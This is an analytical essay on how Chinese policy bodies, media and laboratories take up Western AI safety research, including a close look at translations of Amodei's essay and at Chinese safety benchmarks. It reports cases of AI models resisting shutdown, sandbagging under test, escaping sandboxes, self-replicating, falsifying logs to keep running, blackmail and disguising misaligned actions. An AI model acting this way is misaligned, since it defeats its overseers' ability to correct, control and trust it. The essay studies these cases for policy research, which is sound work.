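# How Chinese scholars, standards bodies and officials use Western AI safety research

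## Chinese AI policy bodies and the ways a foreign finding can be taken up

AI safety researchers study how advanced artificial intelligence might do serious harm and how people can prevent it. Much of this research comes from Western universities, companies and nonprofit groups. The risks they study include misuse, where a person gets a model's help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon; deception, where a model hides what it can do or only appears to share its developers' aims; and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Researchers look for all of these by testing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In late 2023 Britain and the United States each founded a government body called an AI safety institute (AISI). *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) describes an AISI's main task as establishing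 whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it tends to use them.

Chinese scientists, standards committees and regulators read and use Western AI safety research. Some name their sources, but many do not, so tracing a Western finding into a Chinese rule requires knowing which institutions it might have passed through and being careful about what counts as proof that it did.

### From the margins to the Third Plenum

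The standard history up to the summer of 2024 is *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan 2024), by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Sheehan dates the first signs of concern to about 2020. In 2021 Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University and director of a large state laboratory, co-wrote a paper on artificial general intelligence. He and his coauthors feared that such a system might repeatedly improve itself until it far surpassed human thought, and they held that without countermeasures the result would be catastrophe. Researchers abroad had argued over this for years. The paper mattered because Gao was then the only scientist who had led the Politburo in a study session on AI. That September an expert committee of the science ministry issued a set of ethical norms, including one to keep AI always under human control.

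China's binding rules did not take up foreign AI safety findings. Its first two AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required "safety/security evaluations", but the regulator's aim was to stop politically sensitive content and infringements of citizens' economic and social rights.

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 drew more attention to the subject. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-funded institute, devoted a full day to frontier safety, with Western guests. In October Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Xue Lan, who had chaired the science ministry's committee, coauthored a paper on extreme AI risks with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The same month Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that repeats the 2021 wording about human control. A few weeks later China signed the Bletchley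 Declaration on frontier AI at Britain's safety summit. Sheehan is wary of reading much into the signature. The declaration imposed no duties, and Chinese officials had reason to fear exclusion from international rule-making whether or not they shared the concern about frontier AI.

Policy texts caught up unevenly in 2024. In February the national cybersecurity standards committee advised developers to watch for deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, noted in a talk that year that the committee set no concrete tests for these risks (Ng, in *AI Policy in China*). The committee's first draft of a national standard, in May, left these "long-term risks" out. In July the Third Plenum, a meeting at which party leaders set long-term economic and social policy, called for oversight of AI safety. Ng counted this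 directive among the strongest public signs of concern among top leaders. The official study materials, with Xi among the editors, refer approvingly to EU legislation, the international safety summits and some American standards.

### One word for safety and security

In the party's own English translation, the plenum promised to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese word translated as "safety", *anquan* (安全), also means "security", and the choice of word changes what the promise suggests. "Safety" suggests that officials will check whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or escape its operators' control, while "security" suggests that they will guard models against hackers and keep forbidden political content out of their answers.

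The clause's grammar does not settle what it means, so Sheehan looks at where it appears in the document. It is in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biosecurity and directly after a call for stronger cybersecurity. Generative AI content is covered elsewhere. He concludes that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind. That seems right, but it leaves open which threats they meant. The official explainer lists employment, privacy and "norms of international relations", and only a later article in *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, calls for "frontier safety technology".

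Official translators often have to choose between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*. On the cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the word is translated as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) has "safety" in its English name but, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, describes its foreign counterparts as "AI security research institutions". Its Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of the English order, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) note in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*.

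The English and Chinese versions of a document sometimes differ in more than emphasis. The same three authors reprint a bilingual document that CnAISDA shared in Paris in 2025. The English text proposes early warning *thresholds* for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese text proposes only early warning. Testers can measure a model against a threshold, and Western developers had built their safety pledges around thresholds, so someone who read only the English would think the Chinese side had borrowed the idea more exactly than its own text shows. Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues (2025) caution readers of their *China x AI Reference list* about such gaps between official versions.

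### The bodies

In practice, the meaning of *anquan* depends a good deal on who implements it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of the internet, data and AI, has written most of the binding rules, and companies must undergo its review before offering a generative model to the public. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide written after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, describes an agency that for years focused mainly on political content but has, over roughly two years, widened its attention to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents. The CAC did not need new regulatory tools to do this. Ng had pointed out in 2024 that its model registry and compulsory self-assessments could also cover help with biological weapons if regulators became concerned about that.

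Two bodies under the CAC do much of the detailed work. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, writes most Chinese AI safety standards, which tell companies how to meet the CAC's rules. It brought in a cyberspace research academy, a CAC data and technology centre, other research institutes and companies for the 2026 edition of its governance framework, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, issues security warnings and co-released the framework's 2025 edition.

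The industry ministry has its own experts in the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that has tested AI products since 2018. CAICT also manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose members include many developers. CAICT's testing platform, Fangsheng, checks model output for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". It also checks for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations", which Elmgren and Guest see as a possible sign of concern about loss of control.

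Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institute, is closer to the foreign literature. Its OpenCompass platform ranks models on existing benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), including TruthfulQA, which Western researchers wrote to test whether models repeat common falsehoods. The lab also leads a working group on safety evaluation under an industry association that the CAC manages. CNCERT/CC, Tsinghua, Baidu and Huawei are all members, so a foreign test that the lab adopts can easily reach people who help draft standards.

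University scholars have more influence on Chinese policy than company executives do, largely because they fill the government's advisory bodies. The central university is Tsinghua, where Yao and Xue both work. Xue heads its Institute for AI International Governance, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, is the institute's honorary chair. CnAISDA is a network of these existing institutions that its leaders present abroad as China's counterpart to the AISIs. In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues found no evidence that it had its own staff or budget, or that it tested models. Sheehan has heard that it falls under the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planner that coordinates AI policy across ministries.

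He also notes that the people best placed to talk to Americans often hold little power in the system, while those with power often have little experience of foreigners, or little wish to gain any. If that is so, someone will usually need to pass a Western finding from the first group to the second, and it may well no longer be identified as Western by the time it gets there.

### Three forms of uptake

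*Uptake* here means using a foreign finding, concept or method in a Chinese text, test or rule, with or without naming the source. It takes three forms.

A **named citation** identifies the foreign author, organisation or document. For instance, CAICT's 2024 report on its model benchmarks prominently cites Hinton's fear that AI might take over from humanity.

An **unattributed paraphrase** restates a foreign finding without its source. In a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour, TC260 credits only "relevant industry reports" (业界相关报道). The box describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to try to raise their test scores. The last example fits the July 2026 intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing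 models, which is discussed in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), but TC260 mentions neither company.

An **adaptation** keeps the structure of a foreign test, policy or law but changes the content to fit Chinese priorities. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, frontier developers pledged to write safety frameworks with thresholds for unacceptable risk. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. The industry alliance under CAICT later issued domestic commitments, which seventeen Chinese companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues treat these commitments as China's version of the Seoul pledge.

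FLAMES, a Shanghai AI Lab benchmark, tests whether models are fair, safe and lawful, and whether they respect traditional Chinese values such as harmony, benevolence and courtesy. Elmgren and Guest identify no foreign template for it, so it is safer to call it Chinese content in a format that researchers everywhere use than an adaptation of foreign work.

### Why policies travel

Political scientists usually distinguish four reasons why one government adopts another's policy. Charles Shipan and Craig Volden set them out in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), a study of how smoking bans spread among American cities. In *learning*, a government adopts a policy because it saw the policy work elsewhere. In *imitation*, it copies a government it wants to resemble, whatever the policy achieved. In *competition*, it acts because it fears losing ground to a rival, and in *coercion*, a stronger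 party pressures it to act.

Real cases tend to mix these mechanisms. Sheehan reports that in 2024 foreign contacts told the Chinese side that it would need its own safety institute even to be considered for the new international network of AISIs. CnAISDA followed. This suggests imitation and some pressure, though a condition of entry is far from compulsion. There is less evidence of learning.

In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), a study of Southeast Asian diplomacy, Amitav Acharya argues that local people adapt foreign norms through *localisation*. They select from a norm, reframe it and graft it onto their existing beliefs and practices until the two fit. TC260's framework looks like an example. It discusses loss of control at length, in terms a Western researcher would recognise, but its list of risks inherent to AI also includes the use of export controls by "individual countries" to cut off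 chips and software. Carnegie's study of CnAISDA reaches much the same conclusion, that safety ideas can cross between political systems without a treaty, provided they serve national interests, and that they change in the process.

If every similarity to a foreign idea counts as uptake and every difference as local adjustment, no text could be evidence against localisation. A claim of localisation therefore requires separate evidence that the foreign idea was taken up at all.

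### The problem of proof

Two countries may raise the same concern because one read the other's work, both saw the same event, or each worked it out independently. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes (sealed test environments) and attack real production systems. The warning resembles Western research on loss of control, but two incidents could have prompted it without any safety paper. The Hugging Face intrusion was by then public knowledge, and in August, researchers said, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. These explanations overlap, because news of both incidents came largely from abroad.

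Naming a source is the best evidence that someone read it, but it does not show that the source changed a decision. An official may cite a famous foreigner to support a conclusion already reached.

Distinctive wording can also suggest that a Chinese document drew on foreign research. TC260's box mentions a disabled shutdown script, a detail so specific that whoever wrote it had very probably seen an account of a particular experiment. "Under human control", which appears in the 2026 framework, is much more general. The phrase would fit in any Western safety paper, but it can also be traced back through Xi's 2023 initiative to the science ministry's 2021 norms, which predate ChatGPT and the first safety summit. The 2021 committee may have taken it from foreign reading, but the 2026 drafters could have found it in earlier Chinese documents.

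It is easier to rule out a source by timing than to confirm one. TC260 released its framework on 14 September 2026. The next day a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied to questions about American researchers' warnings that China had "noted recent remarks by some in the US AI industry", and then mentioned the framework (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026)). Nobody drafts a bilingual document of some 130 pages in a few days, so the warnings can have influenced at most how Beijing presented the framework.

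Shared personnel and programmes have given Chinese policy bodies and Western researchers opportunities to exchange ideas, though they don't show that any particular idea passed between them. Xue Lan chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms and later wrote with Bengio and Hinton. The World Internet Conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, alongside CAICT.

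A talk in Shanghai in July 2024 shows that these clues can suggest borrowing without establishing it. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, proposed an "AI-45° Law", under which safety should advance in step with capability, and illustrated it with a chart. Elmgren and Guest found the chart "reminiscent" of one that METR, an American group that tests frontier models, had published in September 2023. The dates fit, and Zhou was speaking at a forum on frontier AI safety, where METR's work would probably have been known. But Elmgren and Guest report no citation, and a diagonal line between two axes is easy to think of independently.

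## How Chinese media translate and report Western writing on AI risk

Chinese technology media make clear where their stories on AI risk come from. Headlines often give the foreign author's job because it is a big reason readers click, so most of this coverage counts as named citation. It is harder to establish how much of the original reaches the reader.

The path of one essay, "The Adolescence of Technology" by Dario Amodei, is fairly easy to follow. Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and is one of the best-known supporters of US controls on chip exports to China. He published the essay, which was 38 pages long according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), on 26 January 2026. He asks readers to picture a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that might exist by about 2027, equivalent to some 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate.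 He then lists what a national security adviser should worry about. The "country" might have hostile aims of its own. Terrorists might use it to kill on a large scale, or a government or company might use it to seize power. It might also put huge numbers of people out of work and concentrate wealth. Finally, the speed of progress might have effects that nobody foresees. Amodei's harshest words about China are in his discussion of the seizure of power.

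AI Era (新智元), a WeChat account with millions of followers, published a Chinese summary of Amodei's essay the next day. Calvin Duff judges the summary faithful in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), a study of how Chinese media covered four such essays. The summary's writer compared the coming power of AI to a sword of Damocles and called Amodei "gentle and elegant", even though he wants to keep advanced chips out of China.

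On 29 January the financial news service Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) followed with a long article and an attached translation. The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state media outlet, also covered the essay. Threads about it on the question-and-answer site Zhihu (知乎) drew nearly 280,000 views.

Wallstreetcn's article for investors, *Human civilization faces the most severe test!* (2026), opens with the heavy investment in AI computing power and soon turns to Amodei's forecasts of 10–20% annual growth and the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. It also covers safety, reporting that Anthropic runs filters against bioweapon requests (at a cost of about 5% of its spending on running some models), studies the inner workings of its models, and backed transparency bills in California and New York.

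### What one translation leaves out

Wallstreetcn labelled its text a full translation. Duff describes it as complete except for the paragraph on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a threat. Comparing Amodei's original essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, with the English version of the Wallstreetcn article on the brokerage platform Longbridge suggests that more is missing. The Longbridge version is translated back from Chinese and gives one of Amodei's earlier essays at least three different titles, so it is unreliable for exact wording, but missing sentences and paragraphs are easier to spot. The table covers the section on seizing power.

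| Passage in Amodei's original | In Wallstreetcn's version |
|---|---|
| Warning of a possible "global totalitarian dictatorship" | Missing |
| AI surveillance, second of four tools that favour autocrats | Missing; the list has three tools |
| Worry about TikTok as CCP propaganda aimed at children | Missing; the rest of the paragraph on propaganda is there |
| The CCP, first in a ranked list of dangerous actors | Missing; democracies come first |
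| Call not to sell chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the CCP | Missing; the argument that chips are the main bottleneck is there |
| China's lag of several years in making advanced chips | Present |
| Taiwan as a democracy to defend | Present, twice |
| Democracy as perhaps the only viable form of government | Present |

The most distorted part is Amodei's ranked list of the actors he fears. He gives them "in order of severity", with the CCP first and AI-capable democracies second. Wallstreetcn's version still presents the list in order of severity but leaves out the first entry, which may not have been deliberate, so Amodei appears to rank democracies as the worst danger.

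Other references in this version don't match the text before them. Amodei imagines an AI that advises a state on strategy and perfects the "three" methods of seizing power listed before it, but only two are listed. In a passage on chips, he dismisses the arguments for "this sale", though no sale has been mentioned.

The translation keeps Amodei's proposal that democracies use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within, and his description of Taiwan as a democracy under attack. An official censor seems unlikely to have left those in and cut a remark about TikTok. The cuts look more like the work of someone who searched the text for the party's name. Every mention of the CCP in the section is gone, but the sentence about China's lag in chips, which names only the country, is still there. This is a guess, and it does not explain why the warning about a global dictatorship,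 which does not mention the party, is also missing.

Some of the differences have no obvious political meaning. A clause about the Fourth Amendment to the US constitution is missing, and the news article gives the possible annual revenue of future AI companies as $3 trillion, while the translation below it gives $30 trillion. Some of the cuts that Duff does not report may have been made when the article was translated into English on Longbridge, whose staff could have had their own reasons for caution.

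### Sixty-one sources on four essays

Duff is a British diplomat who was last posted to Hong Kong and trained in written Chinese for the job. He did the study on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. His supervisor was Oliver Guest, who coauthored the studies of CnAISDA and of China's AISI counterparts. Duff collected 61 mainland sources on four essays whose authors all expect superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a few years.

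Chinese media ran over 20 articles each on Amodei's essay and "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues about an American–Chinese race to superintelligence. They ran 13 on "Situational Awareness", in which Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for an American Manhattan Project to stay ahead in AI. Some of those appeared about a year after it was published, when the returns of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund drew financial media to him. Only six articles covered "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligence.

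Duff does not explain how he searched, so it is unclear what share of the coverage his counts represent. He takes the larger numbers for the newer essays as a sign of growing Chinese interest, perhaps helped by DeepSeek's success in early 2025. He may be right, but older articles are also harder to find, and Amodei was a much more famous author than Aschenbrenner.

Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. Duff estimates that "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay each reached over a million readers in total, and that the other two each reached hundreds of thousands. An estimate based on views counts some people more than once, since anyone who follows the subject probably opened several articles.

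He rates AI Era and Synced (机器之心), another WeChat account with millions of followers, as the best of the sources. Mainstream sites regularly republish both. State-affiliated outlets gave the essays much less coverage, with The Paper covering two and a state-backed think tank discussing a third.

Duff classified 85% of the sources (about 52 of the 61) as neutral, meaning that they took no position on what they reported. He describes the overall pattern as "serious, sympathetic engagement", but the figure supports "serious" better than "sympathetic". A translator who adds no comment has not endorsed anything, and technology accounts that mainly publish summaries of foreign news probably treat most of it this way. Duff has no comparison with Chinese coverage of other Western essays, which would settle whether the neutrality reflects sympathy. Still, most of these articles gave readers the arguments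 without telling them to distrust the authors.

It is also unclear how he classified a Zhihu thread, where dozens of people may disagree. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, by the forum users jeanne_ and eeeee, describes one such thread as it stood in April 2025, with about 155,000 views. Some contributors took the forecast seriously, partly because Kokotajlo had been right before. Others called it half science fiction, or suspected it was meant to influence American policy. Many objected to the role it gave China. One asked why former OpenAI staff should hate China when, by his figure, Chinese immigrants made up 28% of OpenAI.

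### The gap between 60% and 18%

Only 43% of Duff's sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, mostly in passing, although he considers it a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60% among articles on "AI 2027" and 18% among articles on Amodei's essay.

Duff gives the percentages without the counts, but the counts can be estimated. The two less popular essays account for 19 of the 61 articles, which leaves 42. The split that best fits both percentages is 12 of 20 articles on "AI 2027" and 4 of 22 on Amodei. This split is an inference and fits a little loosely, since it gives "AI 2027" exactly 20 articles and Duff reports "over 20" for each.

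Of the 42 articles, 16 mention the rivalry. If those 16 were distributed at random, a split at least as uneven as 12 and 4 would occur about 1% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.01), so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap. The size of the gap is far less certain. The observed difference is 42 percentage points, with a standard 95% interval of roughly 12 to 63.

Even that result overstates the evidence, because the test treats every article as an independent decision and these articles often were not. jeanne_ and eeeee noticed that several early Chinese pieces said "AI 2027" has 76 pages, when it has 71, which suggests that their writers were copying one another. If one writer leaves China out and three others copy the piece, the test counts four decisions. Duff also gives no rule for what counts as a mention. If he had judged four borderline articles the other way, two for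 each essay, the split would be 10 of 20 against 6 of 22, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

The difference may also have more to do with the essays than with the people who covered them. "AI 2027" is the story of a race with China, in which Chinese spies steal an American model and an invented Chinese company, DeepCent, competes with the Americans. Retelling it without China takes some effort. Amodei's essay is easy to summarise with hardly any mention of China, because a summary can cover the risks of rogue AI, bioweapons and unemployment instead. The difference is therefore weak evidence that Chinese editors grew more cautious in the nine months between the two essays.

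The 60% figure looks about right for "AI 2027". jeanne_ and eeeee describe nine early Chinese items, and by their descriptions five took up the rivalry in some form. But Duff may well have counted some of the same items, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

### Caution or taste

jeanne_ and eeeee thought that most of the writers who left China out were censoring themselves, for fear of losing their accounts or worse. Duff largely agrees. All four originals seem to open freely in mainland China, and some Chinese outlets do discuss the passages about China, neither of which would be likely if the state had ordered them removed. He adds a more innocent reason, that readers of technology news may simply care more about the technology than about great-power rivalry.

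Taste probably helps explain which essays get attention. "Superintelligence Strategy" is mostly about deterrence between states, and it got the least attention of the four. Taste is less helpful in explaining cuts within an essay. Wallstreetcn put the original at about 19,000 words, and a translator who keeps nearly all of that saves very little time by skipping the paragraph on the CCP.

Replacing a sensitive term is better evidence of caution than cutting a passage, because an editor might cut a political passage just for being dull. A Chinese headhunting firm that translated Amodei's essay kept his claim about the "CCP" but changed the name to "large state entities". A blogger who covered "AI 2027" at length, including the theft of the American model, called China "East Big" (东大). Another blogger titled his summary "a science fiction article" and then discussed China's AI ambitions and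 even Taiwan. jeanne_ and eeeee interpret that title as self-protection, though he may just have thought the scenario was far-fetched.

Chinese editors also don't avoid AI politics in general, and they willingly published geopolitical stories in which China appeared as a partner. In April 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on existential risk with Xue Lan and another Chinese academic, Zeng Yi. Several sites carried a prominent Chinese commentary that dwelt on Sanders's proposal for an international treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements.

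Self-censorship therefore seems the better explanation for most of the cuts within the essays. The state still plays a part, since writers expect to be punished if they leave these passages in. But each editor has to guess what is allowed, so the cuts are uneven. This is consistent with a translation that omits references to TikTok but keeps those to Taiwan.

When an editor guesses what to cut, syndication carries the cuts to other outlets. AI Era covered "AI 2027" within a day of its release. Its article gave a timeline from the world's most expensive AI in late 2025 to December 2027, when humans have only months left to control their future, but omitted every reference to China. The article went from WeChat to Sina Finance, a large financial site, and then to The Paper, a state outlet. jeanne_ and eeeee could not tell whether the author, an editor or an official had decided to remove the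 references. AI Era probably made the cut before the article left WeChat. If so, the omission in The Paper's version is weak evidence of what the state wanted.

### From readers to policy

Duff concludes that Western writers on AI safety can reach a Chinese audience without trying to, and that diplomats and scholars in US–China talks can assume their counterparts already know the basic ideas. That assumption holds for rogue AI and bioweapons but is riskier for the strategic half of Amodei's argument. In its news article, Wallstreetcn tells investors that he considers chip export controls simple and extremely effective, but not that China is the country he wants to keep chips from. Someone who knows the essay only from such coverage might take him for a scientist worried about technology, and be surprised in a meeting to learn that his case for safety includes staying ahead of China.

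Duff has less evidence of influence on policy. He suggests that contributors to AI Era and Synced may sway officials and employees of Chinese AI companies, and cites Sheehan's research on how academics and journalists bring foreign debates into regulation. This route is plausible, but page views do not show who read the articles. The study does not connect any article about the four essays to a decision by an official or developer.

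The study also dates from May 2026, before the Western debate turned to the pace of AI development, the subject of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July and an essay by Amodei in September. People in Beijing followed that debate. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, listed "Pacing the Frontier" among the topics of its 23 September issue, along with TC260's new framework. But the newsletter is written in English, so the listing doesn't show what Chinese media told their own readers.

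All four of Duff's essays are forecasts and political arguments by well-known people, written for a general audience. Editors could attract readers with a famous name and a frightening prediction tied to a date. A paper on detecting deception in a model offers neither, and its most likely Chinese readers are researchers who can read it in English and don't need AI Era to summarise it.

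## How Chinese researchers and laboratories cite Western safety work

Researchers have to list their sources in academic papers, so ideas are usually easier to trace there than in news articles or regulations. Most Chinese papers on AI safety cite foreign work by name. A citation does not always mean that researchers used the work, however, because they cite some works only to show that they know the field.

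### Seven hundred papers

Concordia AI's database of Chinese technical papers on AI safety includes more than 700 papers from April 2023 to November 2025, according to its newsletter issue *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Output grew quickly over that period. Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reports 6 papers a month for the first seven months and nearly 15 a month for the next six. Those 13 months account for roughly 130 papers, which leaves about 570 for the remaining 19 months, or 30 a month. This estimate assumes that Concordia kept its rules the same and did not add many older papers later.

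Concordia's database includes a paper if it studies large models or AI systems for science and Chinese authors contributed substantially to it. The database leaves out safety work on smaller models, so it misses much of the research on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. It also leaves out military AI and most of what English speakers call security, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft. It therefore covers much less than the Chinese word *anquan* does.

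Concordia adapted its categories, which include alignment, robustness and monitoring, from taxonomies by Dan Hendrycks, the American coauthor of "Superintelligence Strategy". Using Western categories is reasonable if the aim is to see how much Chinese research a Western reader would recognise, but it makes the database a poor guide to any Chinese safety research that developed along other lines.

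Some research is also hard to classify as Chinese or Western. In 2024 Concordia identified 11 key groups, each with a senior author on at least three of the papers. One was at Microsoft Research Asia, part of an American company. Another was at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, but Concordia left it off its map of research groups because the people who did the safety work were in the United States.

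### Repeating an American test

The best-known Chinese use of a Western test dates from December 2024, when a team at Fudan University in Shanghai studied self-replication, in which an AI system sets up a working copy of itself without human help. OpenAI and Google had tested their own models for this and reported very low risk. The Fudan team said it followed the companies' method. It tested Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (72 billion), both open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. The team reported that systems built on each model could copy themselves, and announced that these systems had crossed a red line.

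This is uptake in a strict sense, since the team named a foreign method and applied it again. It is not a replication, because the team tested different models, so both sets of results could be correct. Results also depend on the software around the model, because a language model can only produce text and needs other programs to run commands and read the results. A team that writes better programs may get a model to succeed at a task it would fail with another team's software.

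Shanghai AI Lab later reached a less alarming conclusion than Fudan. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) covered 18 models, including the two that Fudan had tested. The lab placed most models in its "green" zone for self-replication, meaning the risk is manageable. The only exceptions it mentions are some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and it does not class either of the models Fudan tested as a reasoning model. If the lab ran this test on all 18 models, it gave its safest rating to two models that Fudan had said crossed a red line.

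The two teams probably meant different things by a red line. Fudan's claim was only about whether a system could copy itself, while the lab also considers where a model runs and who or what might cause the harm. The Fudan result does not represent a settled Chinese view, and Chinese researchers went on to study the question. *AI Safety in China #23*, another issue of Concordia's newsletter, lists a later paper that tries to quantify the self-replication risk of AI agents.

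### Surveys, methods and borrowed words

A survey can spread foreign ideas more widely than a single experiment. In 2023 a group led from Peking University wrote *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, which organises a largely Western literature around four aims: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Gao Wen, a co-author, had led a Politburo study session on AI. Surveys also make sources harder to trace, because later authors can cite the survey for an idea instead of the researchers who first had it.

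Other teams try to improve a specific Western method. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to a written list of principles. Concordia's 2024 report describes a team that tried to improve on it by building a library of safety guidelines and combining them with the user's input. Some of the team worked at Microsoft Research Asia, so this may be partly a case of one American company building on another's idea, rather than a clear case of Chinese researchers doing so.

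Vocabulary is weaker evidence. A benchmark from Tianjin University tests models for "power-seeking", "self-awareness" and "reward myopia", all terms that English-speaking alignment researchers were already using. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment as an affiliation for several of its researchers. OpenAI popularised the word "superalignment" in 2023 as the name of a team working on the control of superhuman AI, which it dissolved less than a year later. The Beijing laboratory's founders very probably took the word from OpenAI, but the name doesn't show whether its researchers use OpenAI's methods.

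### New work on agents

By spring 2026 many Chinese safety papers were about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the telecoms company China Mobile tested ten frontier models in situations where an agent could finish its task only by doing something malicious. With eight of the ten models, the agents misbehaved more than 65% of the time.

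The researchers identified two main triggers, self-preservation and loyalty. In one example of self-preservation, an agent that expected a shutdown falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. Agents acting out of loyalty bent the rules for the person or organisation they served, at the expense of everyone else's safety. Stronger reasoning made the agents less likely to deceive strategically but more likely to break a rule openly and justify it.

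Anthropic had published similar experiments in June 2025, in which models that faced replacement sometimes resorted to blackmail. The Beijing team may well have built on them. But self-preservation is an old worry in AI theory and science fiction, and anyone who studies agents might think of testing for it, so the similarity is better evidence of shared concerns than of borrowing.

Shanghai AI Lab used Western work more directly in AgentDoG, a safety monitor that flags an agent's dangerous behaviour and explains where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. The lab released it in three sizes, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models. The developers report that it is better than two American models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, at diagnosing why an agent went wrong. They also published a benchmark of 500 human-checked agent interactions, which foreign researchers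 can use to test the claim.

AutoControl Arena, from a Fudan team around Yang Min, a coauthor of the self-replication study, simulates a company's computer system so that safety testers can see how an agent behaves in it. Building such a simulation by hand takes a long time, but a language model that simulates the whole system may be inconsistent about which files exist. The Fudan team uses ordinary program code for the parts that must stay consistent, such as files, databases and tool output, and a language model for dialogue and other changeable parts.

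In these environments, weaker agents mostly did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones learned to disguise misaligned actions as legitimate work. Western researchers who study deception want to know whether it grows with capability, and this result suggests it might. Laboratories anywhere could also use a tool for making tests cheaply.

### The Shanghai framework

Western companies began publishing safety policies for their most capable models in late 2023. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of American AI developers, lists the first three documents as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and METR's introduction to the idea. Twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The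 policies typically set out how a company will identify risks, which capabilities or risks it will treat as thresholds, what safeguards it will add when a threshold is reached, when it will pause, and who decides.

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025, and it has most of the same parts. A *red line* is an outcome the authors consider unacceptable. A *yellow line* is an early warning, usually a concrete scenario that could lead to such an outcome. Assessors place a model in a green, yellow or red zone based on the deployment environment, the threat source (such as a criminal or the model's own tendencies) and the enabling capability, meaning what the model can do that makes the harm possible. A model in the green zone is fit for routine use with continuous monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled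 deployment, and if a model is in the red zone, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

The lab's technical report applied this scheme to seven areas. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the lab could not rule out that most belonged there for biological and chemical risks too. Newer models scored gradually worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion between agents.

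Western companies' policies make commitments about their own products, but Shanghai AI Lab used the same structure to grade other developers' models. Ten of the 18 models it graded came from American or European companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the lab could not make any of those companies suspend anything. The lab also develops its own models, called Intern, but did not include them. Its zones therefore look like pause commitments but work more like a product review.

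#### What the lab credits and what it does not

The technical report cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, METR and a 2024 paper by Phuong and colleagues, who developed tests for dangerous capabilities at Google DeepMind. All five citations appear in a single bracket in the first paragraph of the introduction, after a sentence about the "lively conversation" over frontier risks. The report names these sources only for the subject in general. For the red and yellow lines, it cites the lab's own framework with Concordia. Someone who read only the technical report could easily think these thresholds were a Chinese invention, although Western companies had been using thresholds for well over a year.

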